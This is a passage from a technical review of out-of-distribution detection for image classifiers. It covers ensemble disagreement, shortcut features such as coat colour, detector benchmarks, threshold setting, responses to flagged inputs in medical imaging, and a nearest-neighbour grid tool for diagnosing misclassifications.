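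Whether the networks were pretrained matters even more. Chen and colleagues state that the three VGG networks started from random weights, but not whether the Inception-v3, MobileNet and ResNet had been pretrained on other pictures. Their published code does not settle the question, since it runs on ready-made demonstration data and requires no deep-learning library. Software libraries commonly supply Inception-v3, MobileNet and ResNet already trained on ImageNet, which includes over a hundred breeds of dog. If Chen and colleagues used those versions, some members of the ensemble had learned about the shape of dogs from pictures in which colour and species vary independently. Part of the gain would then come from the extra data, and the comparison with networks trained from scratch would be unequal.

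This would matter less for the digits, because ImageNet has no digit classes, although general features for edges and curves might still help. It also makes little difference to someone who wants to build a detector, since pretrained networks are easy to obtain. But it means these results don't show that an ensemble trained only on dark dogs and light cats can be relied on to learn shape by itself.

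### Colourless digits and wrongly coloured digits

Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) found an apparently opposite result in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, where shortcuts made the members of a deep ensemble disagree more. They grouped handwritten digits into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9) and coloured them red, green and blue by class in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They then trained ensembles of three small networks on 10,000 images and tested them on uncoloured zeros, a digit the networks had never seen.

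When the colours were a perfect or near-perfect guide to the class, the ensemble members tended to give different answers with almost complete confidence, so disagreement was close to its maximum. Networks trained without colours were mildly unsure and disagreed mildly. The zeros were equally new to both ensembles, so the level of disagreement reflected the use of a shortcut as well as the unfamiliarity of the image. The plots include only the 20% of predictions with the lowest confidence, so it is hard to judge how common strong disagreement was overall.

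The result may differ from the one on Chen and colleagues' digits because Wimmer and colleagues removed the shortcut from the test images, while Chen and colleagues reversed it. To see why that could matter, suppose three members rely entirely on colour. Each adds about 30 to the logit of a class when the matching colour is present, but the exact amounts differ slightly because the members started from different weights. A white digit activates all three colour rules at once because it contains equal amounts of red, green and blue, whereas a green 2 activates only one.

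| Member | Red adds to 1–3 | Green adds to 4–6 | Blue adds to 7–9 | Answer for a white digit | Answer for a green 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | 30 | 28 | 1–3 (95%) | 4–6 (100%) |
| B | 29 | 33 | 30 | 4–6 (94%) | 4–6 (100%) |
| C | 30 | 28 | 32 | 7–9 (87%) | 4–6 (100%) |

The members disagree confidently about the white digit because the possible answers are nearly tied, so small accidental differences between members decide which one each picks. They agree on a wrong answer for the green 2 because the shortcut clearly favours that answer. In the same way, a white dog's coat colour points clearly to "cat".

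Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Wimmer and colleagues also tested the ensembles on uncoloured digits from 1 to 9. Disagreement was generally weaker than on the zeros but still high when every training digit had been coloured, so the effect does not require an unseen class. These ensembles also relied heavily on colour, since their accuracy on the uncoloured digits was 41%, compared with 97% for networks trained without colours. The AUROC of 0.50 for Chen and colleagues' deep ensemble is also what we would expect if its members agreed confidently about the reversed digits.

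Other evidence fits this explanation less well. When the shortcut was a single coloured pixel in the corner, the members disagreed less than with fully coloured digits. When the correlation was perfect, they even began to agree again later in training, although the test images did not contain the pixel. Removing a shortcut therefore does not always produce disagreement. The two studies also used different networks and different numbers of classes, and neither tested the same ensemble with the shortcut both removed and reversed. The explanation is plausible but untested, and running Wimmer and colleagues' ensembles on digits in the wrong colours would be an easy way to check it. Wimmer and colleagues concede that all members may agree on the same shortcut, which is the dangerous case when the input is a white dog.

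### Why averaging helps

In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) found that disagreement between ensemble members was a poor OOD score by itself and, on average, added nothing to the members' own entropy. They tested five ResNet-50 networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes against nine OOD datasets. Disagreement had a mean FPR95 of 78.8%, much worse than the 62.1% for the entropy of a single network. The average entropy of the members reached 57.5%, and the entropy of the averaged prediction, which also includes disagreement, was no better at 58.0%. These results count against a common explanation for the success of deep ensembles, which is that the training data constrain the members less as a picture becomes more unusual, so their predictions drift apart. If that explanation were right, disagreement should have been a good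 score by itself.

This is partly because members can only disagree strongly if each is confident, and on most of these pictures each was unsure. Xia and Bouganis propose a simpler explanation for why ensembles help. Each member is a detector that makes its own mistakes, and averaging their scores cancels some of them. If so, averaging should improve any good score. Averaging the five networks' energy scores reduced FPR95 from 47.7% to 43.4%, the best result in their comparison.

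These results do not rule out disagreement as a signal for white dogs, because the OOD pictures came from unseen classes or were unrelated to ImageNet. Individual models are confident about a white dog, so any warning has to come from disagreement. The one exception among the nine datasets also suggests that disagreement could help. Disagreement worked best on ImageNet-O, a collection of pictures chosen because a trained network had been confident about them. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the members were confident enough on these pictures to contradict each other. However, their explanation that averaging cancels mistakes also depends on the networks being different. If all five use colour, they make the same mistake on a white dog and averaging cannot cancel it.

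The same idea applies to classification accuracy. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) showed that an ensemble can be right when all its members are wrong, provided that they rely on different shortcuts. In one example, two models classify a brown dog standing on grass as a dog, a cow or a camel. The first associates grass with cows and gives the three classes values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The second associates brown fur with camels and gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both are wrong, but their average is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the ensemble correctly chooses "dog". If these values are probabilities, the entropy of the average is 1.09, almost the maximum of 1.10 for three classes, so a detector would also flag the picture.

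This cannot happen with only cats and dogs, because two wrong models must give the same wrong answer, so their average is also wrong. An ensemble of cat-dog classifiers therefore needs at least one member that classifies the white dog correctly or gives an uncertain prediction.

An ensemble can also combine several scores from one model instead of combining several models. In *COOD*, Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues trained a random forest, which is itself an ensemble of decision trees, to combine 19 OOD measures for classifiers of plant and animal species. At a threshold that rejected 1% of ID pictures, it detected 83.3% of unrelated ImageNet pictures for one dataset, compared with 54.3% for the best earlier measure. On another dataset, it flagged 22.1% of the pictures that the classifier had badly misclassified with more than 80% confidence, while softmax confidence flagged none. But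 the random forest needs examples of what it should reject, so a team can use it only after collecting some white dogs.

### Training members to disagree

If independent training tends to produce the same rule several times, an obvious remedy is to reward members for differing. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, describe an earlier method of this kind called Agree to Disagree. All members learn to classify the training pictures correctly, but they also pay a penalty for agreeing on a second set of unlabelled OOD pictures. If p and q are the probabilities that two members give to the class that the first one predicts, the penalty is

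−ln [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

If two members both give a white dog a 0.98 probability of being a cat, the penalty is 3.24. If the second member gives it a probability of 0.05 instead, the penalty falls to 0.07.

In the two-feature example, the first member has weights (0.3, 0.1) and calls the white dog a cat. The penalty affects the second member just as a labelled white dog in the training data would, so it ends up with weights (0, 1), uses only shape, and classifies the dog correctly. Nobody had to label the white dog, because with only two classes, disagreeing with a wrong answer gives the right one.

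The second set of pictures is hard to obtain. If it also contains ordinary dark dogs, the method pushes one member to get those wrong. Someone therefore has to separate covered from uncovered pictures beforehand, which is the problem the detector was supposed to solve. Comparing every pair of members also takes a lot of computation in large ensembles.

Rubinstein and colleagues use difficult training pictures instead of the second set. Their method penalises ensemble members for agreeing on a picture, and the penalty increases with the ensemble's error on that picture. To save time, it compares only one random pair of members at each step and trains only the last two layers of a pretrained network.

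They also propose a new score, which adds up the highest probability that any member gives each class. (They then divide by the number of classes, which does not affect the ranking.) For the white dog with "cat" probabilities of 0.98, 0.30 and 0.05, the sum is 0.98 + 0.95 = 1.93. For the half-hidden cat, it is 0.55 + 0.45 = 1, the lowest possible value. When all members are certain, the sum equals the number of different classes they predict.

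The table gives AUROC for five-member ensembles trained on ImageNet. The first two columns cover lightly and heavily corrupted ImageNet images, and the last two cover unseen classes from two other collections.

| Ensemble and score | Light corruption | Heavy corruption | iNaturalist | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, confidence | 0.615 | 0.833 | 0.958 | 0.909 |
| Independent members, averaged confidence | 0.619 | 0.835 | 0.958 | 0.911 |
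| Members with varied training settings, averaged confidence | 0.642 | 0.861 | 0.969 | 0.923 |
| Agree to Disagree, new score | 0.599 | 0.850 | 0.971 | 0.939 |
| Disagreement on difficult pictures, new score | 0.681 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.941 |

The new method ranked first in every column, but it reduced classification accuracy. The version that best detected corrupted pictures classified only 1.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, because its five members predicted five different classes for almost every picture, so it could only serve as a detector alongside a separate classifier. The version for unseen classes had an accuracy of 82.9%, compared with 85.4% for a single model, and its lead over Agree to Disagree was very small. Varying only the training settings gave about half of the total improvement without reducing accuracy, which seems a better trade-off.

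Difficult training pictures are also unlikely to help with white dogs. If every dog in the training data is dark, the difficult pictures, such as one of a dog photographed from behind, show dark dogs too. The ensemble's members can disagree about that picture without any of them accounting for white dogs.

A more recent method generates images on which the ensemble's members should disagree. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection in Remote Sensing*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) wanted an ensemble small enough for satellites and drones. They used spiking networks, whose units exchange brief pulses to save energy, and attached five small classifiers, or heads, to one frozen network. Heads trained in the usual way may give nearly the same predictions, since they receive the same features and labels.

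To prevent this, Anumasa and colleagues blurred 30% of the training images at random. The heads learned to classify the sharp images correctly and to disagree about the blurred ones, with disagreement measured as in the entropy split. They chose blur after trying several distortions on five independently trained networks. A strong blur raised the average entropy of the ensemble's predictions from 0.08 to 0.75, while turning the image by 90 degrees raised it only to 0.10.

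Three networks with five heads each did better than a deep ensemble of five full networks, with about 38% fewer parameters. With softmax confidence as the score, FPR95 on one set of unfamiliar aerial images fell from 23.7% to 14.8%, and classification accuracy stayed at about 98%. With a second type of network and the same score, the improvement was much smaller, from 33.6% to 32.0%. When disagreement was the score, the multi-head ensemble of the first type had a higher FPR95 than the deep ensemble on the same images (25.8% against 22.4%), although its AUROC was slightly better. So training for disagreement improved detection by averaged confidence more reliably than detection by disagreement.

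Blurring the pictures of dogs and cats removes fine detail but leaves the colour of the coat. Heads that all followed the colour rule would agree about a blurred dark dog, so the training would push at least one of them away from that rule. But a head could also meet the requirement to disagree by reacting to the blur itself, and still use colour for sharp pictures. And since the network below the heads is frozen, no head can use shape information that the network has discarded.

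### More data and less disagreement

Li and colleagues object to the whole approach because disagreement among models measures uncertainty about which model is right, and that uncertainty shrinks as ID data grows. With unlimited ID data, only one solution would remain and the models would no longer disagree, but unfamiliar pictures would still exist. A detector based on model uncertainty should therefore get worse with more ID data.

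They illustrated this with a network pretrained on ImageNet and a new final layer that distinguished airplanes, dogs and trucks. Instead of training an ensemble, they used a Laplace approximation, which estimates a range of plausible weights around the best ones. As the training set grew, this range narrowed, and detection deteriorated until it was nearly the same as a single model's. This is a small demonstration with one layer and three classes, and a deep ensemble might behave differently, but the logic is sound whenever more data single out one solution.

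Perfectly confounded data never single out one set of weights. In the two-feature example, weights of (0.5, 3.5) give every training picture the same score as (1.5, 0.5), but the first set classifies the white dog correctly, with a score of +2 instead of −4. Ordinary training rarely produces such weights, but if an ensemble were built to include them, its members could still disagree about white dogs, however many dark dogs they had trained on.

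## Testing a detector and deciding what to do with flagged samples

The detectors described so far did well on some kinds of OOD pictures and badly on others, so a test is useful only if it includes the kind of gap its user is worried about. To test for unseen combinations of class and feature, a team removes every example of certain combinations from the training data, trains the model on the rest, and checks whether the detector flags the removed pictures.

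### Holding out whole combinations

When a test holds out combinations of values, each individual value still has to appear in the training data. If a pet test removed all light-coloured animals from training, a white dog would have a new colour, which is probably easier to detect than a new combination of familiar values. *Imagine the Unseen World* (2023), a benchmark for visual models, follows this rule. It reserves some combinations for testing and controls what share of them appears in training.

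*When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) compares networks trained on different numbers of object-viewpoint combinations. It adds two useful controls by giving every network the same held-out test set and the same number of training pictures. If the number of pictures also varied, a network that saw fewer combinations might do worse simply because it had less data.

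The test should also remove all the groups that the real data lack. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) studies the case where one of four groups is missing, but the dog and cat data of Chen and colleagues lack two, light dogs and dark cats. Removing only the light dogs would make the test too easy. In the two-feature example, keeping dark cats in the training data is enough to make the maximum-margin classifier ignore colour and label white dogs correctly.

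*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) uses the same design on a larger scale. It puts ten digits in four colours on four backgrounds, which makes 160 combinations, and holds out four pairs of digit colour and background colour, such as cyan on deep red, which removes 40 of them. For the CelebA photographs, it trains on 51 combinations of attributes such as hair colour and smiling, and holds out 23 others, each of which differs from at least one training combination in a single attribute.

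A team whose data contains no white dogs can test its detector using a public dataset in which species and colour vary independently, or by holding out a combination it does have, such as cats outdoors. The second option gives only indirect evidence about white dogs, because the embedding may represent backgrounds more strongly or more weakly than coat colour.

It helps to train a second model on the same number of pictures with the held-out groups included. If the detector flags white dogs just as often for this model, it is reacting to something other than their absence from the training data, such as the brightness of the picture. The team should also report how many of the misclassified white dogs the detector flags, since a correctly labeled white dog does no harm if the detector misses it.

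Testing every combination soon takes many runs of the model. Three distortions with six levels each already make 216 combinations. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) ran only the tests with one or two distortions, such as blur and contrast, and trained a random forest to predict a classifier's accuracy under three or four. The aggregate error was below 7%, with 60–80% fewer runs of the model. An OOD score might be harder to predict than accuracy.

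### Why results on unrelated pictures do not carry over

Chen and colleagues' deep ensemble detected letters almost perfectly but did no better than chance on digits with reversed colours. A letter differs from the training digits in many features, so a score based on only a few of them can still flag it. A reversed digit combines familiar features in a new way, so detecting it requires a score that uses both features and reflects which of their values occur together in the training data.

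Liu and colleagues found a similar drop for familiar parts in new arrangements. The CLIP version of softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.902 on four standard OOD collections, but only 0.688 on real classes with similar parts and 0.545 on generated pictures of objects with a misplaced part. The ranking of the methods also changed. ViM, a score that combines embeddings and logits, was the worst existing method on the standard collections (0.619) and the best on the generated pictures (0.763), so choosing a detector by its standard result would have ruled it out.

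Results can also change with the ID data. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) compared seven detectors for vision-language models on 17 ID datasets, and every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one. They explain this by two kinds of evidence in the logits: how strongly a picture matches its best label, and how far that label stands out from the others. On a dataset of bird species, using the largest logit as the score gave an FPR95 of 2%, while a softmax score, which discards the overall strength of the match, gave 23%. They recommend retesting whenever the ID data or the model changes.

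The colour of an artefact can affect how well a detector finds it. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detectors and found that most were better at detecting artefacts that resembled the part of the image the classifier relies on. For a classifier of reddish skin lesions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. They also recoloured artefacts digitally to rule out other differences between the pictures. A hospital whose doctors use black pens would therefore learn little from a test with red ink.

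Tests on unrelated images are still useful, because wrong files do reach medical software. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) mentions chest X-rays that end up among photographs of the retina. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for a detector tested on 50 brain scans and 50 other images, such as photographs and X-rays. Its false-positive rate was 2%, so its only error must have been flagging one brain scan, and it caught all 50 of the other images. But catching all 50 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%, and the test included no CT scans or damaged MRI scans, which the paper describes as harder.

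### Setting the threshold

ID pictures are enough to set a threshold. The team scores a validation set of ID pictures that played no part in training. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a procedure that then gives each new picture a p-value:

p = (1 + validation pictures with an equal or higher OOD score) / (1 + all validation pictures)

The detector flags the picture if p is at most α, the false-alarm rate the team will accept. With 999 validation pictures and an α of 5%, it flags a picture if at most 49 validation pictures score at least as high, because (1 + 49) / 1,000 = 0.05. An ID picture then has at most a 5% chance of being flagged, whichever score the team uses.

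That 5% is an average over all the validation sets the team might have drawn, so the false-alarm rate with any one set can be higher. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) shows how to correct for this with a stricter cut-off. To be 90% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, a team with 999 validation pictures needs a cut-off of 0.041. With only 99 pictures, it needs 0.02, so the detector will catch fewer OOD pictures.

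The guarantee also assumes that new ID pictures are like the validation pictures. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, describe a case where this assumption failed. In 2023, they ran Google's mammography system at two British screening services, without affecting patients' care, using a threshold based on data from 2016. The system marked 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers marked 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team reset the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. This threshold was for suspected cancer, but a threshold on an OOD score can go out of date in the same way.

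### How many flags are right

A threshold set on ID data limits the rate of false alarms, but the share of flags that are correct also depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a service receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. A detector that flags 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs raises 495 false alarms, so even if it catches every OOD input, only 100 of its 595 flags are correct.

Ming and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 69.35% for Mahalanobis distance on spurious OOD samples. At that rate, the detector catches 31 of the 100 OOD inputs, and 6% of its 526 flags are correct. They measured 0.80% on unrelated pictures, and at that rate it catches 99, and 17% of its 594 flags are correct. Even if a detector caught all 100, only 17% of its flags would be correct, so a better score can't raise this figure further unless the threshold changes.

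| OOD inputs in 10,000 | False alarms | Caught at FPR95 of 69.35% | Flags that are right | Caught at FPR95 of 0.80% | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 3 | 0.6% | 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 495 | 31 | 6% | 99 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 307 | 41% | 992 | 69% |

A figure of 6% is well above chance, because 526 inputs chosen at random would include only about five OOD inputs. Flagging 1% of ID inputs instead of 5% would reduce the false alarms to 99. It would also catch fewer OOD inputs, and FPR95 doesn't measure how many fewer.

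### Refusing, referring, falling back or logging

A service can respond to a flag in four ways:

- **Refuse to answer.** This prevents a wrong label but leaves the user with nothing. If the detector works well, the refusals will fall mostly on the same people, such as owners of white dogs.
- **Refer the picture to a person.** This usually gives the best answer, but it takes time and limits how many pictures the service can flag.
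- **Fall back to a simpler rule.** For the pets, this could be a classifier that sees only outlines. It avoids the colour shortcut but will make more mistakes on ordinary pictures.
- **Only log the flag.** This costs almost nothing and protects nobody at the time, though the log can later reveal a pattern.

To compare these options, suppose the classifier mislabels every OOD picture and 25 of the 495 ID pictures that the detector flags. A wrong label carries a loss of 20 units, a refusal 3, and a referral 2, and referral always gives the right label. The simpler rule adds no loss of its own but mislabels 20% of the pictures it receives. With the weaker detector, referral gives a loss of 526 × 2 = 1,052 for the flagged pictures, plus 69 × 20 = 1,380 for the OOD pictures the detector missed. The table leaves out errors on unflagged ID pictures, which are the same in every row.

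| Response | Total cost at FPR95 of 69.35% | Total cost at FPR95 of 0.80% |
|---|---|---|
| Only log | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Refer | 2,432 | 1,208 |
| Refuse | 2,958 | 1,802 |
| Fall back | 3,484 | 2,396 |

With the weaker detector, referral is barely better than logging the flags, and refusing is worse than logging because the classifier had labelled 470 of the 526 flagged pictures correctly. With the better detector, every other response is better than logging. The penalties matter as much as the detector. If the penalty for a wrong label were 100 units, as it might be for a missed tumour, refusing would be better than logging even with the weaker detector.

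This calculation treats all flagged pictures alike. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the best rule for individual pictures. The rule adds the classifier's risk of error if the picture is ID to a multiple of the ratio between the picture's probability under the OOD distribution and its probability under the ID distribution. The service should refuse if the sum is too high. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) similarly sets separate penalties for rejecting ID samples and accepting OOD samples. In practice, an OOD score has to replace the ratio of probabilities. The rule still supports using both confidence and an OOD score, because a half-hidden cat and a white dog need a second look for different reasons.

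### Referral in medical imaging

Many radiology tools run with little monitoring, according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*. The best evidence from routine use is about referring suspicious scans rather than OOD samples, but it shows what people do with flags and how long they take.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a system used at German screening sites. Radiologists first read each mammogram without the system's advice. If they found nothing suspicious in a mammogram that the system had classified as highly suspicious, it showed an alert prompting them to look again. Among 260,739 women, the system showed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses (about 9% of all alerts).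 The median reading time was 99 seconds for cases with an alert, compared with 30 seconds for cases the system had classified as neither normal nor highly suspicious.

In the British GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a system flagged 1,345 cases, or 12.4%, for an additional reading. These readings led to the recall of 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer, so fewer than 1% of the flags led to a cancer detection. However, about 90% of the extra readings took no longer than a routine mammogram reading. In a simulation with a stricter threshold, the system flagged 896 cases, which included 10 of the 11 cancers. Reviewing the other 449 cases therefore detected one more cancer. That may well be worth the readers' time in cancer screening, but it might not be in applications where a missed case does little harm.

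Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) came closer to OOD detection in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*. They used five separately trained networks to check a commercial detector of bleeding in the brain on 2,919 existing CT scans. The commercial detector was wrong on 592 scans. At least one of the five networks disagreed with it on 454 of these, but all five repeated its mistake on the other 138, so the ensemble missed almost a quarter of the errors even though its members had different designs. Most of the 138 scans showed very faint bleeding or something that closely resembled bleeding.

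The benefit again depended on the base rate. Fang and colleagues flagged a report of no bleeding only if all five networks disagreed with it. When 30% of scans showed bleeding, correcting the flagged errors would have improved accuracy by 3.4% in relative terms, with false alarms on 1.1% of cases. When 5% showed bleeding, the improvement was 0.41%, with false alarms on 1.4% of cases.

Referral by confidence alone can look very good on ID data. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) tested a brain scan classifier that referred its least certain 5% of cases. Accuracy was about 96.3% on all cases and 98.0% on those that remained, so about half the errors must have been in the referred 5%. However, the study had no OOD scans, so it did not test for confident errors on unseen combinations.

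### Testing whole batches

Some shifts in the data involve no unusual pictures. Suppose 5% of the dogs in a training set are light-colored and the classifier often gets them wrong. If a service that uses the classifier becomes popular with owners of light-colored dogs, its accuracy will fall, even though every new picture resembles some of the training pictures. Scoring each picture separately gives no reason to flag any of them, but comparing a batch of recent pictures with the training data can reveal the change.

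Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tested this approach on 130,486 images of the retina. Their network for detecting diabetic eye disease found between 50% and 79% of the cases that needed referral, depending on the patients' ethnicity, so a change in the mix of patients could make it less safe. They simulated such changes by drawing one sample from the whole dataset and another from a subgroup.

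The best method was a classifier-based test, which trains a second network to distinguish the two samples and then tries it on images held back from training. If the network does better than guessing, the samples differ. The table shows how often the test detected each shift after training on 1,000 images, for different numbers of held-back images.

| Shift | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images | 200 images | 500 images |
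|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other conditions | 0.36 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Image quality | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Patients' sex | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

People cannot tell a patient's sex from these images, and the test rarely detected a change in the patients' sex ratio. With 30,000 training images, however, it detected the change 79% of the time. Shifts towards ethnic groups that were rare in the original data were easier to detect than a shift towards the largest group.

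These shifts were simulated, but *AEGIS* reports a similar effect of batch size for a real difference between two hospitals. Its test compared 34 patient features and distinguished the hospitals with an AUROC of 0.82 for batches of 25 patients and 1.00 for batches of 100 or more. Larger batches take longer to collect (*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, 2026), so a clinic with few patients may have to accept a less sensitive test or a later warning.

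Counting logged flags is a simpler batch test. If all 10,000 inputs are ID, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise about 500 flags, with a standard deviation of 22. The weaker detector in the base-rate example raises 526 flags when 1% of inputs are OOD, which could easily be chance, and 757 when 10% are OOD, which is too many to be chance. The expected number should be based on earlier weeks of normal use, because a threshold set on 999 validation pictures can easily be off by 70 flags in 10,000. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends doing this kind of monitoring with control charts, which plot a statistic over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range.

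An alarm doesn't prove that the classifier is making more mistakes. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the embeddings of chest X-rays in directions that don't affect the output of the classifier's final layer, so its predictions stayed the same. A monitor that compared embeddings raised an alarm in all six of these harmless cases, while one that compared logits raised none. Across 30 ordinary changes to the images, such as blur and brightness, the embedding monitor's alarm rate was 97% and the logit monitor's was 52%.

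Logits are a poor guide to whether a classifier is relying on a shortcut. A classifier that calls white dogs cats with 98% confidence gives them much the same logits as light-coloured cats, so a monitor that tracks logits might detect only a rise in the share of pictures classified as cats. After an alarm from either monitor, someone should label a random sample of the recent pictures and check the classifier's accuracy on them.

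## Finding the cause with nearest-neighbour layouts

A detector can put a picture of a white dog at the top of a list of suspicious pictures, but the score doesn't identify the cause, which determines the remedy. If the training data contain no white dogs, someone should collect some, but if similar training pictures are mislabelled, someone should correct the labels.

Comparing the flagged picture with the training pictures that most resemble it often suggests the cause. A machine learning expert who worked with Chen and colleagues did this for a misclassified picture of a white dog and found that the closest training pictures all showed white cats. The team then built a tool that makes the same comparison for thousands of pictures.

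### The display

The tool first uses a neural network to compute an embedding of every picture. It then uses t-SNE to place the pictures as points on a plane, where pictures with similar embeddings usually land close together. Finally, it moves each point into its own cell of a grid. The hue of a cell shows the class, and a darker shade means a higher OOD score.

The user can put the training and test grids side by side to see which classes differ, or combine both sets in a single grid, where circles mark training pictures and squares mark test pictures. The single grid makes it easy to see which training pictures surround a dark square. The user can also click through to the pictures themselves and see saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the prediction.

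Pictures in a scatterplot overlap, whereas a grid gives each picture its own space. But *Human-Guided Image Generation for Expanding Small-Scale Training Image Datasets* (2024) points out that grids show the boundaries between clusters less clearly. It uses a scatterplot instead, with short text labels written by a multimodal language model to describe what nearby pictures contain.

A large dataset does not fit on one screen, so the overview in Chen and colleagues' tool shows a sample that over-represents sparse regions with many OOD pictures. This makes white dogs easier to find but would exaggerate how common they are. Zooming in shows pictures that the overview left out.

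### From scattered points to a full grid

Moving the points into cells is an assignment problem. Let w(i, j) be the distance on the plane between picture i and the centre of cell j, and let δ(i, j) be 1 if picture i goes into cell j and 0 otherwise. The tool has to minimise

Σ w(i, j) × δ(i, j)

over all pictures and cells, with exactly one cell per picture and one picture per cell. (If there are more cells than pictures, blank pictures fill the rest.)

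The Jonker-Volgenant algorithm solves this exactly. It places the pictures one at a time, searching each time for the chain of moves that makes room for the new one with the smallest increase in the quantity being minimised. For N pictures, it runs N searches of about N² steps each, so the number of steps grows with N³. With 2,025 pictures that is over eight billion steps, which is too slow for a display that has to redraw whenever the user zooms.

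Most pictures end up close to where t-SNE put them, so Chen and colleagues consider only the k nearest grid cells for each picture. A search then takes about kN steps and the whole assignment about kN². They call this a kNN ("k nearest neighbours") method, but the neighbours here are grid cells, not other pictures as in the neighbour distance used for OOD scores. Setting k to 100 gives each picture 100 possible places on the screen. All the information about similarity comes from the earlier t-SNE step.

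The restriction can make a full assignment impossible. If three pictures have only the same two candidate cells, one of them cannot be placed. By Hall's theorem, a full assignment exists if and only if every group of pictures has at least as many distinct candidate cells as pictures.

Chen and colleagues meet this condition by changing the candidates until every cell is a candidate for exactly k pictures. They start with the most crowded cell and remove its link to the most distant picture. They then link that picture to the nearest cell that has fewer than k links and is not already one of its candidates. If no such cell exists, they try the crowded cell's next most distant picture.

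This process can't get stuck. The N pictures have kN links in total, so if one cell has more than k links, another must have fewer than k. The crowded cell has more links than the other one, so at least one of the pictures linked to it is not yet linked to the other cell and can switch.

Hall's condition holds once the repair is complete. Any group of s pictures has s × k links, and no cell has more than k links, so the group must link to at least s different cells.

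Suppose there are four pictures and k = 2. The cells are in a row with centres at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and t-SNE has put three of the pictures near the left end.

| Picture | Position | Distances to cells 1, 2, 3, 4 | Two nearest cells | Candidates after repair | Final cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 3 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.2, 0.8, 1.8, 2.8 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| C | 1.4 | 0.4, 0.6, 1.6, 2.6 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2 |
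| D | 4.5 | 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 4 |

A, B and C have only two candidate cells between them, so no full assignment exists at first. Cells 1 and 2 have three links each. The repair starts with cell 2 because its links are longer in total, and replaces its longest link, to A, with a link from A to cell 3. It then replaces cell 1's longest link, also to A, with a link from A to cell 4. Every cell now has two links, and the best assignment has a total distance of 2.5 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 3.8.

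Without the restriction, the lowest possible total is 3.4, with A in cell 1, B in 2, C in 3 and D in 4. The shortcut makes the total 12% higher and puts the leftmost picture in the third cell. With realistic numbers, the increase is negligible. Chen and colleagues arranged 2,025 pictures from each of five datasets with k = 100, and the total distance was less than 0.1% above the minimum. The assignment took about 0.6 seconds, compared with 2.9 to 4.9 seconds for the exact method. Reducing k to 50 shortened the assignment by less than 0.12 seconds and left the total up to 0.35% above the minimum. These times exclude t-SNE.

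The paper justifies the repair by wrongly describing the check for a full assignment as NP-hard, because there are so many groups of pictures to examine. Hall's theorem does refer to every group, but standard matching algorithms don't have to examine them one by one. They either find a full assignment or identify a group with too few cells, and they do so in polynomial time. The repair is still valid, but a smaller change would also have worked. In the example, keeping all the original links and adding one from C to cell 3 would have allowed the best total of 3.4.

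### What the neighbours revealed

Chen and colleagues tried the tool with two machine learning experts and a classifier for cats, dogs, rabbits, tigers and wolves. The classifier had 6,327 training pictures and 12,282 test pictures. One expert found four regions of interest in the test grid, opened each one and compared its pictures with the training data.

| Flagged test pictures | Wrong label | What the training data contained | Diagnosis |
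|---|---|---|---|
| Light dogs and dark cats | cat, dog | Dark dogs and light cats | Missing coat colours |
| Cartoon cats and dogs | rabbit | No cartoons nearby, but many rabbits with prominent ears | Missing style |
| Huskies | wolf | Very few huskies | Missing breed |
| Tabby cats with black stripes | tiger | Mostly cats without obvious patterns | Missing coat pattern |

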